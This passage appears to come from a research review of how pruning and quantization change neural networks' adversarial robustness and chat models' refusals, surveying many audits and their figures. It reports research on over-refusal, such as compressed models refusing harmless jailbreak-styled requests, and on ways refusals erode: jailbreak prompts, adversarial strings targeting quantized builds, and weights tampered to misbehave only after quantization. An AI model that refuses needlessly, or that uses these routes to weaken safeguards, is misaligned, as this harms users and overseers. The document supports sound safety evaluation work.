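An attacker may have the original public model but not the compressed version running on a phone or camera. Ye and colleagues tested this situation on MNIST by attacking adversarially trained full-sized networks and giving the altered images to pruned ones. In nearly every case, the pruned network was more accurate on these images than on images made to attack it directly. For example, the smallest network pruned from the widest one was about 92–93% accurate under transferred attacks and 88% accurate under direct attack.

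Attacks can also transfer less well to quantized networks. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) cites earlier work that found this, as well as a study in which 8-bit networks on small devices resisted some attacks better than their full-precision counterparts. The attacks in that study used only the networks' outputs, either confidence scores or labels. *Breaking TinyML* points out that they were designed for full-precision networks and did not account for the hardware. An attacker who adapts to the quantized model may do better, as Gupta and Ajanthan did with gradients. Poor transfer makes an attack less convenient, but also means that testing a compressed classifier with attacks made on the original will overestimate its robustness.

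### How the cost varies with method and degree

Removing whole filters usually reduces robustness more than removing scattered weights. Sehwag and colleagues found that deleting the smallest half of VGG16's filters lowered its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51% to 34.7%. Choosing the filters with HYDRA instead raised this only to 38.0%, whereas using HYDRA to delete 90% of the individual weights left it at 49.5%. Piras and colleagues' benchmark included four methods that could remove either filters or individual weights. At 90% sparsity on ResNet18, three of the four produced less robust networks when they removed filters. Theories based on crowding predict this result, because filter pruning narrows the layers. But filter pruning also has to discard useful weights along with useless ones, which could explain the difference without crowding.

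How much a network can be pruned without losing robustness depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, networks pruned with HARP lost almost no robust accuracy when sparsity rose from 95% to 99%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the same increase cut the robust accuracy of a larger network, ResNet50, from 22.9% to 12.6% with HARP and from 19.7% to 10.4% with HYDRA. In the original HYDRA experiments, which used PGD attacks, removing 95% of the weights cut robust accuracy on ImageNet from 32.0% to 21.4%, a much larger loss than on CIFAR-10, and raised the share of correct answers that the attack overturned from 47% to 55%.

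This is some of the best evidence that the effect depends on how demanding the task is, because the larger network broke down sooner under the same pruning methods. But the pattern isn't perfectly regular. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the robust accuracy of HARP's ResNet18 rose from 42.1% unpruned to 46.0% at 95% sparsity, then dropped to 34.4% at 99%, while VGG16 stayed near 44% throughout.

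Quantizing to 8 bits appears safe for networks that are already robust. Sehwag and colleagues quantized their pruned networks to 8 bits and lost less than half a percentage point of clean or robust accuracy, even after pruning 99% of the weights. At 5 bits and below, rounding activations can seriously reduce robustness unless training also limits how much each layer amplifies a disturbance. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a review of earlier experiments, describes a method that combines pruning, quantization and adversarial training. The method's developers concluded that compression can preserve robustness if it takes attacks into account, but may reduce it otherwise.

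## Does quantization weaken a language model's refusals?

Quantizing a chat model to 8 bits usually leaves its refusal rate almost unchanged. At 4 bits, the rate may fall, rise or stay the same, depending on the model and how the software rounds its weights. The 4-bit case matters most in practice because chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, often made by someone other than the developer who tested the original.

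### Why audits disagree

The properties of a quantized copy of a model, called a build, depend on the method used to make it. Two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text to choose the 4-bit values. Builds for llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, come in formats such as Q8_0, Q4_K_M and Q2_K, where the number is the approximate bits per weight. Researchers have audited different models, methods and behaviours, and have reached different conclusions.

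Hong, Duan and colleagues published an early audit in 2024, using a broad set of trustworthiness tests. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports that the audit found quantization generally safer than pruning, and that Llama 2 models kept or improved their fairness at 4 bits or more. Other results from 2024 were mixed. Kumar and colleagues found that moderate quantization could make models more resistant to jailbreaks, while excessive quantization made them more vulnerable. Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis found that quantized models were more resistant to transferred attacks but less resistant to direct ones.

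In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested 66 quantized variants and found no method that was consistently the safest. They scored replies with a language model whose judgments they had checked against human labels. The ranking of methods depended on the test. For example, the methods AWQ and QUIK did about equally well on one set of safety questions, but AWQ reduced safety more on another. Some quantized Llama models stayed stable on both sets even at 2 bits.

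Al Hakim and colleagues compared five methods on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On two sets of harmful requests in English, the 4-bit versions gave harmful replies at most 3 percentage points more often than the originals. The increases were larger in other languages. The table shows the share of safe replies to harmful requests for two of the models.

| Model and language | Original | AWQ, 4 bits | GPTQ, 4 bits |
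|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 83.3% | 80.6% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, English | 87.1% | 87.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Korean | 81.3% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Arabic | 81.4% | 77.6% | 72.3% |

Some of the loss may reflect poorer language ability, because nonsensical replies went into a separate category and didn't count as safe. For the GPTQ build of Llama 3.1, the result also depended heavily on the test. Its accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, but its rate of harmful replies on one of the English request sets rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

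*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the largest drops in refusals. It audited 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The table shows the largest change in refusal rate, up or down, for each format, based on labels from a language model judge. The last column counts the versions that failed a combined check of safety results and judge labels.

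| Format | Builds | Largest change in refusals | Builds rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 points | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 points | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 points | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 points | 1 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 points | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 points | 3 |
| AWQ | 5 | 56.8 points | 4 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 51.4 points | 5 |

Q4_K_M, AWQ and GPTQ all store weights at roughly 4 to 5 bits, but the largest change with AWQ and GPTQ was about 20 times the largest change with Q4_K_M. The GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B fell the most on the study's direct refusal measure, losing 68 points.

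Kadadekar mainly tested whether engineers can skip safety tests when a build's output still looks good. In nine builds, refusals fell by at least 10 points although a standard text-quality score fell by less than 2 points or improved. For the GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B, that score rose by 8.5 points. Across the six models, each quality measure correlated positively with each safety measure in some models and negatively in others. Engineers therefore can't infer from good text quality that a build's refusals haven't weakened.

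### Decisions near the boundary

A language model refuses or complies by how it starts its reply. Quantization rounds the model's weights, which changes the scores the model gives to possible openings. Let the margin m be the score for refusing minus the score for complying. A model that always picks the higher-scoring option refuses whenever m is positive.

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama studied such margins in 16 language models in 2026. As *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) summarizes their result, quantization changes a margin roughly according to

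m′ ≈ c·m + b,

with c usually below 1. Shrinking alone can't change a decision. If c = 0.8 and b = 0, a margin of 0.5 becomes 0.4 and the model still refuses. But a smaller margin is easier for random error to overturn, and such errors change decisions in both directions. A shift b has a more systematic effect. If c = 1 and b = −0.4, every refusal with a margin below 0.4 becomes compliance, and no compliance becomes a refusal.

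Models may differ in which effect dominates. *Sirius-Tiamat* reports almost no shrinkage in a small model built to make decisions instead of writing text. The model's margins shifted downward by 0.02 at 8 bits, 0.43 at 4 bits and 1.23 at 3 bits, and the random error also grew. In both accounts, decisions that start with small margins are most at risk.

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports the same concentration in two other decision models. In one of them, the original gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 on 16% of questions, and those questions accounted for 86–90% of the answers that changed at 4 bits. One 4-bit build changed the answer on only 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original was at least 90% confident. If refusals behave similarly, a quantized model will still refuse the requests that the original refused firmly, but its refusals of jailbreak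 prompts are more likely to change, because a good jailbreak brings the model close to the boundary between refusing and complying.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) is the most careful test of how 4-bit rounding affects refusals. Kaya tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Kaya fixed the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data they applied to, but the record of this is in a private repository rather than a public registry.

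The study used two settings. In the forced start, the model received one of 562 harmful requests and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and had to continue from there. In the free start, the model received one of 400 published jailbreak prompts and wrote the reply from the beginning. Every build received the same prompts as its original and always chose the most likely next token. A language model then judged whether each reply did what the prompt requested.

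An 8-bit build of each model, used as a control, predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the original, but most of its replies in the forced start were worded differently. The judge's label changed on 9.6% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and 3.0% for Qwen3-4B. These changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so each model's rate of harmful replies stayed within 1.2 percentage points of the original's. A changed reply to a single prompt is therefore not evidence that quantization weakened a model.

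For this reason, Kaya compared the number of changes in each direction. When Qwen2.5-3B went from 16 bits to 4 in the forced start, the label changed on 101 prompts. Only the 4-bit build gave a harmful reply on 68 of them, and only the original did on the other 33. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the difference would typically be about 10 prompts. The actual difference was 35 prompts, or 6.2% of the total, which raised the rate of harmful replies from 18.0% to 24.2%. The other two models showed no significant shift in this setting.

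Human labels gave a larger estimate for Qwen2.5-3B, 19.4 points, but with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The interval is wide because Kaya checked only 25 of the 393 prompts where the judge had labelled neither reply harmful. Each of those 25 stands for about 16 prompts, so a single pair of replies among them with differing human labels moves the estimate by 2.8 points. The direction is much more certain than the size. Kaya labelled all 101 prompts where the judge's labels differed, and found only the 4-bit reply harmful in 34 cases and only the original's in 9. Kaya was the only human labeller, but did not see which build had written which reply.

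In the free start, the effect appeared in a different model and in the opposite direction. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits, a drop of 10.3 points (calculated before rounding). Its 8-bit build showed no significant change. Kaya had first seen this drop on a separate set of 200 prompts, so its recurrence on new prompts is good evidence that it wasn't a chance finding. Qwen3-4B had shown a 10-point increase on the first set, but this shrank to 3.8 points on the new prompts and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

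The 4-bit Llama model seems to have become more likely to refuse any request written in the style of a jailbreak, so the drop doesn't mean that it became better at recognizing harm. It refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in that style, compared with 9.5% for the original, while refusing plain safe requests about as often as before.

A general loss of ability doesn't explain the shifts either. Kaya measured how well each build predicted the original's replies to harmless prompts. Of the three models, Llama-3.2-3B lost the least by this measure at 4 bits but changed the most in the free start. Another 4-bit format, MXFP4, damaged Qwen2.5-3B's predictions much more than the default format did but left its forced-start behaviour almost unchanged.

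### Testing the rounding error itself

A 4-bit build has the weights W + E, where W is the original weight matrix and E holds the rounding errors. Any error of this size might have pushed Qwen2.5-3B towards compliance and Llama-3.2-3B towards refusal. Alternatively, the shifts might depend on the particular pattern of errors that rounding produced. To find out, Kaya added artificial errors to the original weights:

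- A sign-flipped error, −E, has the same size as the real one but moves every weight the opposite way.
- A shuffled error keeps the same values within each group of 64 weights but assigns them to different weights.
- A Gaussian error replaces the values with random numbers, scaled so that the error in each row of the matrix has the same length as before.
- A scaled error, E/2 or 2E, keeps the pattern and changes the size.

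For example, suppose four weights have rounding errors of 0.03, −0.01, 0.02 and −0.04. Raising the first or third weight makes the model more compliant, and raising the second or fourth makes it less compliant by the same amount. The real errors all increase compliance, and their effects add up to 0.03 + 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.10. Flipping the signs of the errors gives −0.10, and halving the errors gives 0.05. Shuffling them into the order −0.04, 0.02, 0.03, −0.01 gives −0.04 − 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.01 = −0.02, because most of the effects cancel.

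The table shows, in percentage points, how much each error changed Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies with a forced start and Llama-3.2-3B's rate of compliance with a free start.

| Error added to the original weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real error (E) | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Sign-flipped (−E) | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half size (E/2) | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size (2E) | +10.7 | −17.8 |
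| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The results resemble the small example. The shifts grew roughly in proportion to the size of the real error, and the estimated shifts reversed sign when the error did. The six shuffled and Gaussian errors were each as large as the real error, but the shifts they produced averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B. Size therefore affects how far a given error pattern moves the model, but it doesn't determine the direction.

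These tests don't show that rounding is more harmful than random error of the same size. Six random errors, tested one at a time, moved Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, and six is too few to tell whether a shift of −10.3 is unusual. Llama-3.2-3B may also tend to refuse more when its weights change. Two of its three shuffled versions refused considerably more often, and so did its MXFP4 build. That build's compliance was 16 points lower than the original's, even though its errors had almost nothing in common with those of the default format. Kaya estimates that up to a third of Llama-3.2-3B's shift doesn't depend on the sign of the error.

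Other quantization methods gave different results because they round the same weights differently. AWQ reproduced most of Qwen2.5-3B's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama-3.2-3B's (+1.0). Q4_K_M didn't significantly shift either model. Another format with the same 5 bits per weight did shift Qwen2.5-3B, so Q4_K_M's slightly higher precision doesn't explain its result.

Two builds made with the same method can have different rounding errors, which could also explain some of the disagreement between audits. In Kadadekar's tests, refusals by Llama 3.2 3B fell by 23 points with AWQ and 21 with GPTQ. In Kaya's, the AWQ build of that model hardly changed, and the GPTQ build complied with jailbreaks 5 points less often. The two audits used different prompts, but they also used different builds.

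Shifts in refusal don't seem to carry over from one quantization method to another the way errors in ordinary text prediction do. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on web text and found that they mostly struggled with the same inputs, with an average correlation of 0.82 between their errors. An engineer could therefore reasonably use one method's prediction errors to anticipate another's.

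Researchers also haven't found a reliable warning sign inside the model. Earlier work had shown that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations. Kadadekar found that this direction hardly changed in any of the quantized builds tested, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Kaya measured how far each build's activations moved along the direction. The real rounding error moved them the expected way in both models, but so did errors that left behaviour unchanged. Kadadekar also found that neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much quantization error as others, but in harmless builds as well as dangerous ones.

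### Small models that become incoherent

Heavy rounding can also make a model incoherent, which makes refusals harder to measure. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested two Qwen3 models on SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a safe model should refuse. The table shows the share of requests that each build fulfilled, as judged by a language model.

| Build | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | Incoherent replies, Qwen3-1.7B |
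|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 14.67% | 56.67% | 3.11% |
| 8 bits | 13.33% | 59.78% | 3.78% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 11.00% | 60.22% | 7.55% |
| Simpler 4-bit method | 19.00% | 77.56% | 42% |

For Qwen3-4B, the rise from 14.67% to 19.00% is 13 more replies out of 300. Chance alone could easily produce that difference in samples of this size, and Agnihotri and colleagues report a single run without confidence intervals. With the AWQ build, the count fell by 11. In a test of whether the model goes along with requests to deceive, the simpler 4-bit method raised the rate from 42.67% to 53.67%, which is stronger evidence of a change.

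The 21-point rise for Qwen3-1.7B is too large to dismiss as chance, but much of it may come from replies an attacker couldn't use. Agnihotri and colleagues classed 42% of the 4-bit build's replies as incoherent, meaning that more than 30% of a reply's three-word sequences were repeats. They don't report how many of these replies the judge counted as fulfilling the request. If it counted all of them, the build gave coherent harmful replies to only about 36% of requests, compared with at least 54% for the original. If it counted none, the whole rise came from coherent replies. The 4-bit build also scored 9% on a programming test, compared with 41% for the original, so even its coherent replies would probably be less useful to an attacker.

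Most of this damage did not show up on multiple-choice tests. On a test of social bias, for example, the 4-bit build's accuracy fell by less than 3 points, because the model only had to rank prewritten answers. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, which examines more than 1,500 quantized models, reports that smaller models, and those trained on more text, lose more performance at low precision. This fits the view that compression does more harm to networks with little spare capacity, although the study measured general performance, not refusals.

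Agnihotri and colleagues also searched for a string of text that, when added to a harmful request, would make the 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B comply while the original still refused. On 426 new requests, the string widened the gap in compliance between the two versions from 8.2 to 13.6 percentage points. Most of the increase came from the original refusing more often, as the 4-bit version's compliance rose only from 44.1% to 46.2%.

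### Errors in judging replies

The choice of judge can affect the result more than quantization does. In the attack on Qwen3-4B, the 4-bit version's compliance rate was 80.1% when every reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as compliant, but 46.2% when a judge assessed the content. Many of the extra replies sounded agreeable but contained nothing harmful. Kadadekar found a larger gap of 65 points between phrase matching and a language model judge for a Q4_K_M build of Mistral 7B.

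Trained classifiers can fail too. After 8-bit quantization with SmoothQuant, Gemma 7B produced only invalid or irrelevant text, yet two classifiers trained to recognize harmful replies scored the attacks on it as 100% successful. Al Hakim and colleagues noticed the problem and excluded that version from their conclusions, but damage that affects only some replies is harder to spot.

A judge can also miss real harm. In Kaya's forced start, the judge labeled 21% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies harmful, while the human labels implied 38%. Many of these replies began with something like a refusal, then started to comply before reaching the 128-token limit. The human labelers counted a reply as harmful once it had clearly begun to comply, whereas the judge tended to require the harmful content itself. The judge and the human labels agreed on 78% of this model's replies.

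A second language model relabelled 11,470 of Kadadekar's results and agreed with the original judge on 90% of them. None of the ten builds Kadadekar had flagged as dangerous changed category. The judges agreed less often on jailbreaks (86%) than on plain harmful requests (91%). The overall agreement supports the original labels, but both judges could still have made the same errors.

Engineers also quantize judges to save memory, which can change individual labels. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding changed many individual decisions by reward models, which score the quality of replies, but barely altered the models' overall accuracy. Kaya's main judge was a 4-bit model. Such a judge's errors mostly add noise to the comparison if they are equally common on both builds, but they could bias it if one build's replies are more often truncated or incoherent.

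Results also vary between runs because chat models normally choose their words partly at random. Two sampled runs of the unquantized Llama-3.2-3B received different labels on 18.9% of forced-start prompts, compared with 19.4% for an unquantized run and a 4-bit run. By this measure, quantizing the model changed its individual answers barely more than rerunning it did.

### Preserving refusals

The simplest remedy is to use more bits. None of Kaya's 8-bit builds changed any rate significantly after correction for multiple tests. Al Hakim and colleagues tested five methods and found that the two most stable were 8-bit methods that adjust their scales as the model runs.

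Al Hakim and colleagues also propose keeping the weights that matter most for safety at 16 bits and rounding the rest to 4. They score each weight θ as

S(θ) = I_safe(θ) − β · I_gen(θ).

For each weight, I_safe is the average squared gradient of the model's loss on a set of harmful requests, so it is large when a small change to the weight would strongly affect how the model handles those requests. I_gen is the same quantity for ordinary instructions, and β sets how much I_gen counts. A weight scores highly if it matters more for safety than for general use. The method adds a similar score for fairness and protects the weights with the highest totals.

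Llama 3.1 8B gave safe replies to 80.6% of harmful requests in English under ordinary AWQ, and to 90.3% under AWQ with 60% of the weights protected. In Korean, the share rose from 9.6% to 66.1%. But the protected version uses an average of 11.2 bits per weight, more than an ordinary 8-bit build. Protecting only 20% of the weights lowers the average to 6.4 bits. That version still gave harmful replies less often than the original model on two English tests (4.8% against 6.1%, and 6.7% against 9.7%), though accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions fell by 2.7 points.

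The protected model is surprisingly much safer than the original, which gave safe replies to only 15.2% of the Korean requests. Keeping some weights at their original values should at best restore the original behaviour. The remaining rounding errors may have made the model more likely to refuse, as rounding errors did with Llama-3.2-3B in Kaya's study. If so, the model might also refuse harmless requests more often. Al Hakim and colleagues found that general helpfulness was preserved, but such a test may contain few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

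Al Hakim and colleagues compared their score with the one in *Q-resafe* (2025), a method that repairs quantized models through further safety training. With 20% of weights protected, using their score led to fewer harmful replies on one test (6.7% against 9.3%) but more on the other (4.8% against 3.4%), so neither score was clearly better for safety.

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use quantization itself to restore refusals. Their target is damage from fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a particular job and can weaken its safety training. They first fit a simple linear classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests by the original safe model's activations in each layer. When they quantize the fine-tuned model, they adjust the scales and clipping limits to minimize

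‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖² for harmless requests, and
λ · log(1 + exp(−(w·ĥ + b))) for harmful ones.

Here W and h are the layer's weights and input before quantization, Ŵ and ĥ are the quantized versions, w and b define the classifier, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term keeps the layer's output close to its original value. The second pushes the activations for harmful requests further onto the harmful side of the classifier's boundary, where the original model tended to refuse.

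A deliberate choice of quantization settings can strengthen a model's refusals. One method that does this was tested on Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning on data containing up to 20% harmful examples. The method lowered the average harmful score from 37.3% to 7.6%, while accuracy on general knowledge questions fell from 47.9% to 47.2%. It took about 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The test used 8-bit weights and activations, so it doesn't show that the method can repair damage from 4-bit rounding.

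Rounding errors in a quantized model's weights don't affect a filter outside the model, because the filter doesn't use those weights. *MOMAT* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that compares each prompt with stored examples of harmful and harmless requests and blocks the prompt if it seems harmful.

Whichever remedy developers choose, they need to test the finished build against its original. Kaya found that half of Llama-3.2-3B's rounding error was enough to cut its compliance with jailbreaks by 5.8 points, while its ability to predict text hardly changed. Testing only the full-precision model can also miss deliberate tampering, because someone can prepare weights that misbehave only after quantization. Where full safety tests of every build are too expensive, Kadadekar suggests first checking whether the wording of a build's refusals has changed. A score based on this check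 flagged all ten dangerous builds and cleared 23 of the 45 quantized ones, but Kadadekar set its thresholds on the same builds, so it would need recalibrating before use elsewhere.

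## Does pruning weaken a language model's refusals?

Pruning can weaken or strengthen a chat model's refusals, depending on how many weights it removes and which ones. Removing whole layers, or half of all the weights, has usually weakened refusals. Lighter pruning has had small effects in both directions, but in one project, removing a carefully chosen 3% of the weights made several models much safer.

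### A finding that light pruning helped

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, pruned three chat models with 7 billion parameters: LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2. They used a common method called Wanda, which gives each weight the score

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂,

where W_ij connects input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖₂ measures how active input j is on sample text. For each output, Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores. A weight of 0.5 on an input of strength 0.1 scores 0.05, so it goes before a weight of 0.1 on an input of strength 1.

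Hasan and colleagues pruned only the attention layers, removing 10%, 20% or 30% of their weights, and didn't retrain the models. Attention layers hold about a third of LLaMA-2's weights, so even 30% pruning removed only about a tenth of the model's weights.

The test combined 225 harmful tasks with each of ten jailbreak prompts. Pruning raised LLaMA-2's refusal rate by an average of 8.5% across five kinds of task, with the best results at 20% sparsity. At 30% sparsity, LLaMA-2 refused less often than the unpruned model. Vicuna improved moderately, while Mistral, which had refused least before pruning, hardly changed. Pruning every layer of LLaMA-2 helped less than pruning the attention layers alone.

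Hasan and colleagues think that pruning makes a model less easily distracted by unusual text. In the pruned LLaMA-2, the words of the harmful request attended more to each other and less to the surrounding jailbreak. Both this effect and the refusals peaked at 20% sparsity. The pruned model was also worse than the original at predicting jailbreak text, but almost as good at predicting ordinary text.

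But the pruned model might refuse more often only because it is worse at following the jailbreak's instructions. Incoherent output can't explain the gain, because the judge counted irrelevant and inadequate replies as successful jailbreaks. General ability also changed little at 20% sparsity, with accuracy on a broad knowledge test falling from 48.3% to 47.5%. However, many jailbreaks require a model to keep up an elaborate role, and none of the benchmarks tested that skill. A model that fails to keep up the role but still detects the harmful request would refuse more often. It would probably also predict the jailbreak text less accurately, so that result fits both explanations. In the one reply from a pruned model that Hasan and colleagues print, the model still answers under its assigned name before refusing, so it hadn't dropped the role completely.

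They also didn't check whether the pruned models refused more harmless requests written like jailbreaks, as Kaya's 4-bit Llama model did.

Hasan and colleagues' other tests add little. When they put a different set of harmful requests into the same ten jailbreaks, the unpruned LLaMA-2 refused 5,699 of 5,720 prompts and the 20%-pruned version refused 5,706. A gradient-based attack succeeded on 4 of 10 requests against the unpruned model, and on 5, 4, 0 and 4 as sparsity rose from 10% to 40%. They treat the zero as a significant improvement (p = 0.03), but it is the best of four comparisons on ten requests each.

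### Refusals lost and gained on edge devices

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, reached the opposite conclusion. They studied models compressed to run on "edge" devices, such as phones and vehicles, instead of in a data centre. They removed the smallest 10% or 20% of the weights from six chat models, without retraining, and gave each version 100 plain harmful requests. They report that pruning reduced refusals by up to 14 per 100 requests, which they describe as a collapse of safety.

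The results also include the total number of requests on which each model switched from refusing to complying or the reverse. Subtracting the refusals a model lost from its total gives the number it gained.

| Model | Lost, 10% pruned | Gained, 10% pruned | Lost, 20% pruned | Gained, 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 | 11 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 9 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
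| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| All six | 28 | 35 | 44 | 40 |

Across 600 replies, the models had a net gain of seven refusals at 10% sparsity and a net loss of four at 20%. Qwen2.5 at 20% had the most uneven split between lost and gained refusals in the direction of loss, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. The data therefore show that pruning made individual decisions unstable, especially in Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini, but not that it made the models refuse less overall.

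The judge is another reason for doubt, because it counted a reply as a refusal if the first 64 tokens contained any of nine terms, including "sorry" and "dangerous". A helpful answer with a warning could therefore count as a refusal. Li and colleagues argue that refusals depend on small weights that this kind of pruning deletes. To test that explanation, they would have needed to compare this pruning with random pruning and check whether the models' general ability had also suffered.

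### Heavier pruning and damaged language

Removing entire layers has a clearer effect. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, mainly the layers that changed their input least. The share of unsafe requests that the models refused fell from 66–97% to 29–51%. The researchers identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, but this method agreed with a person's labels on 92% of 240 sampled replies.

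The damage extended well beyond safety. The pruned models kept at most 7% of their original scores in mathematics and 5% in calling software functions. Dhoka and colleagues didn't check whether the replies that weren't refusals were actually harmful, so many of them may have been useless to an attacker.

Brief retraining restored much of what the models had lost, but its effect on refusals depended on the training data. The unpruned Qwen2.5 1.5B refused 97% of unsafe requests, but also 51% of harmless requests that sounded unsafe. After pruning and retraining on a mix that included refusals, it again refused more than half of the harmless requests. When the retraining mix left refusals out, the pruned model refused 6% of the harmless requests and 50% of the unsafe ones.

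The usual summary score, which averages the share of unsafe requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered, would hardly show this change. It was 73% for the original model and 72% for the version retrained without refusals. *UniComp* (2026), which compares pruning, quantization and distillation, also combines jailbreak resistance, refusal of misuse and over-refusal into one safety score.

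A pruned model can score better on other safety tests because it is breaking down. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Perplexity*, removed 10–60% of the weights from Llama 2 and Tülu 2 models with four pruning methods. Heavily pruned models wrote less toxic text. With the simplest method, toxicity fell almost to zero because the output was no longer language. When the models had to choose between given answers, their social bias mostly stayed the same or increased.

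*Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) found a broader decline in a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, whose average score for ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness fell from 64.0% to between 53.9% and 61.4%, depending on the pruning method. With SparseGPT, removing two weights from every group of four gave 53.9%, while removing four from every group of eight gave 58.6%. Both remove half the weights, but the larger groups allow more choice over which ones. Neither evaluation shows how pruning affected refusals.

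### Which weights the method removes

Which weights are pruned may matter more than how many. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, found that refusals in Llama 2 chat models depend heavily on about 3% of the weights. If 30 of a layer's 1,000 weights were responsible for most of its contribution to refusals, removing 200 weights at random would delete about 6 of those 30. A method that removes the 200 weights least useful for ordinary text could delete all 30 or none, depending on how useful they are for ordinary text.

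In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) compared ways of choosing which half of the weights to remove from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They either removed the smallest weights or used the pruning method Wanda with one of two kinds of sample text. The table shows how often the models complied with 100 harmful requests, given plainly or with an added string designed to break refusals.

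| Weights removed | Llama 2, plain | Llama 2, added string | Llama 3, plain | Llama 3, added string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| Wanda, sample of refusals | 17% | 13% | 1% | 4% |
| Wanda, ordinary instructions | 17% | 24% | 4% | 13% |
| Smallest weights | 60% | 35% | – | – |

(The plain requests lacked the usual chat formatting, which may be why the unpruned Llama 2 complied with them more often.)

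With the same scoring rule and sparsity, including refusals in the sample text preserved more resistance in both models. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, but the gap between Wanda and removing the smallest weights is too large for that. The judge checked only for refusal phrases, though, so part of the 60% could be damaged text. Removing the smallest weights damaged Llama 3 so badly that Chhabra and Khalili left out those results.

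Chhabra and Khalili also looked for a cause inside the models. A single direction in the activations still controlled refusal after pruning, but the best place to read it moved to a different layer or token in four of five pruned models and in none of the four quantized ones. They link this movement to the loss of safety, but their own results include a counterexample. The Llama 3 model pruned with ordinary instructions lost more resistance than the version pruned with refusals, even though the position moved only in the latter.

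In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025) studied pruning that chooses which channels (inputs to a layer) to skip while the model runs. Their version checks whether incoming prompts resemble harmful ones and, if so, keeps the channels that are most active on harmful prompts. At a pruning ratio of 30%, one model refused 57% of jailbreak prompts with this protection, 38% with the standard method and 32% with random pruning. The three methods ranked in the same order in the other two models they tested.

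Wei and colleagues found that removing weights at random damaged both safety and general accuracy, while removing the weights least relevant to safety slightly increased resistance to some attacks. A similar effect could explain Hasan and colleagues' result. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) places refusal behaviour in a model's middle layers and in its MLP layers, which alternate with the attention layers. Pruning only attention would leave the MLP layers intact, which may be why it worked best on LLaMA-2.

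### Pruning to make a model safer

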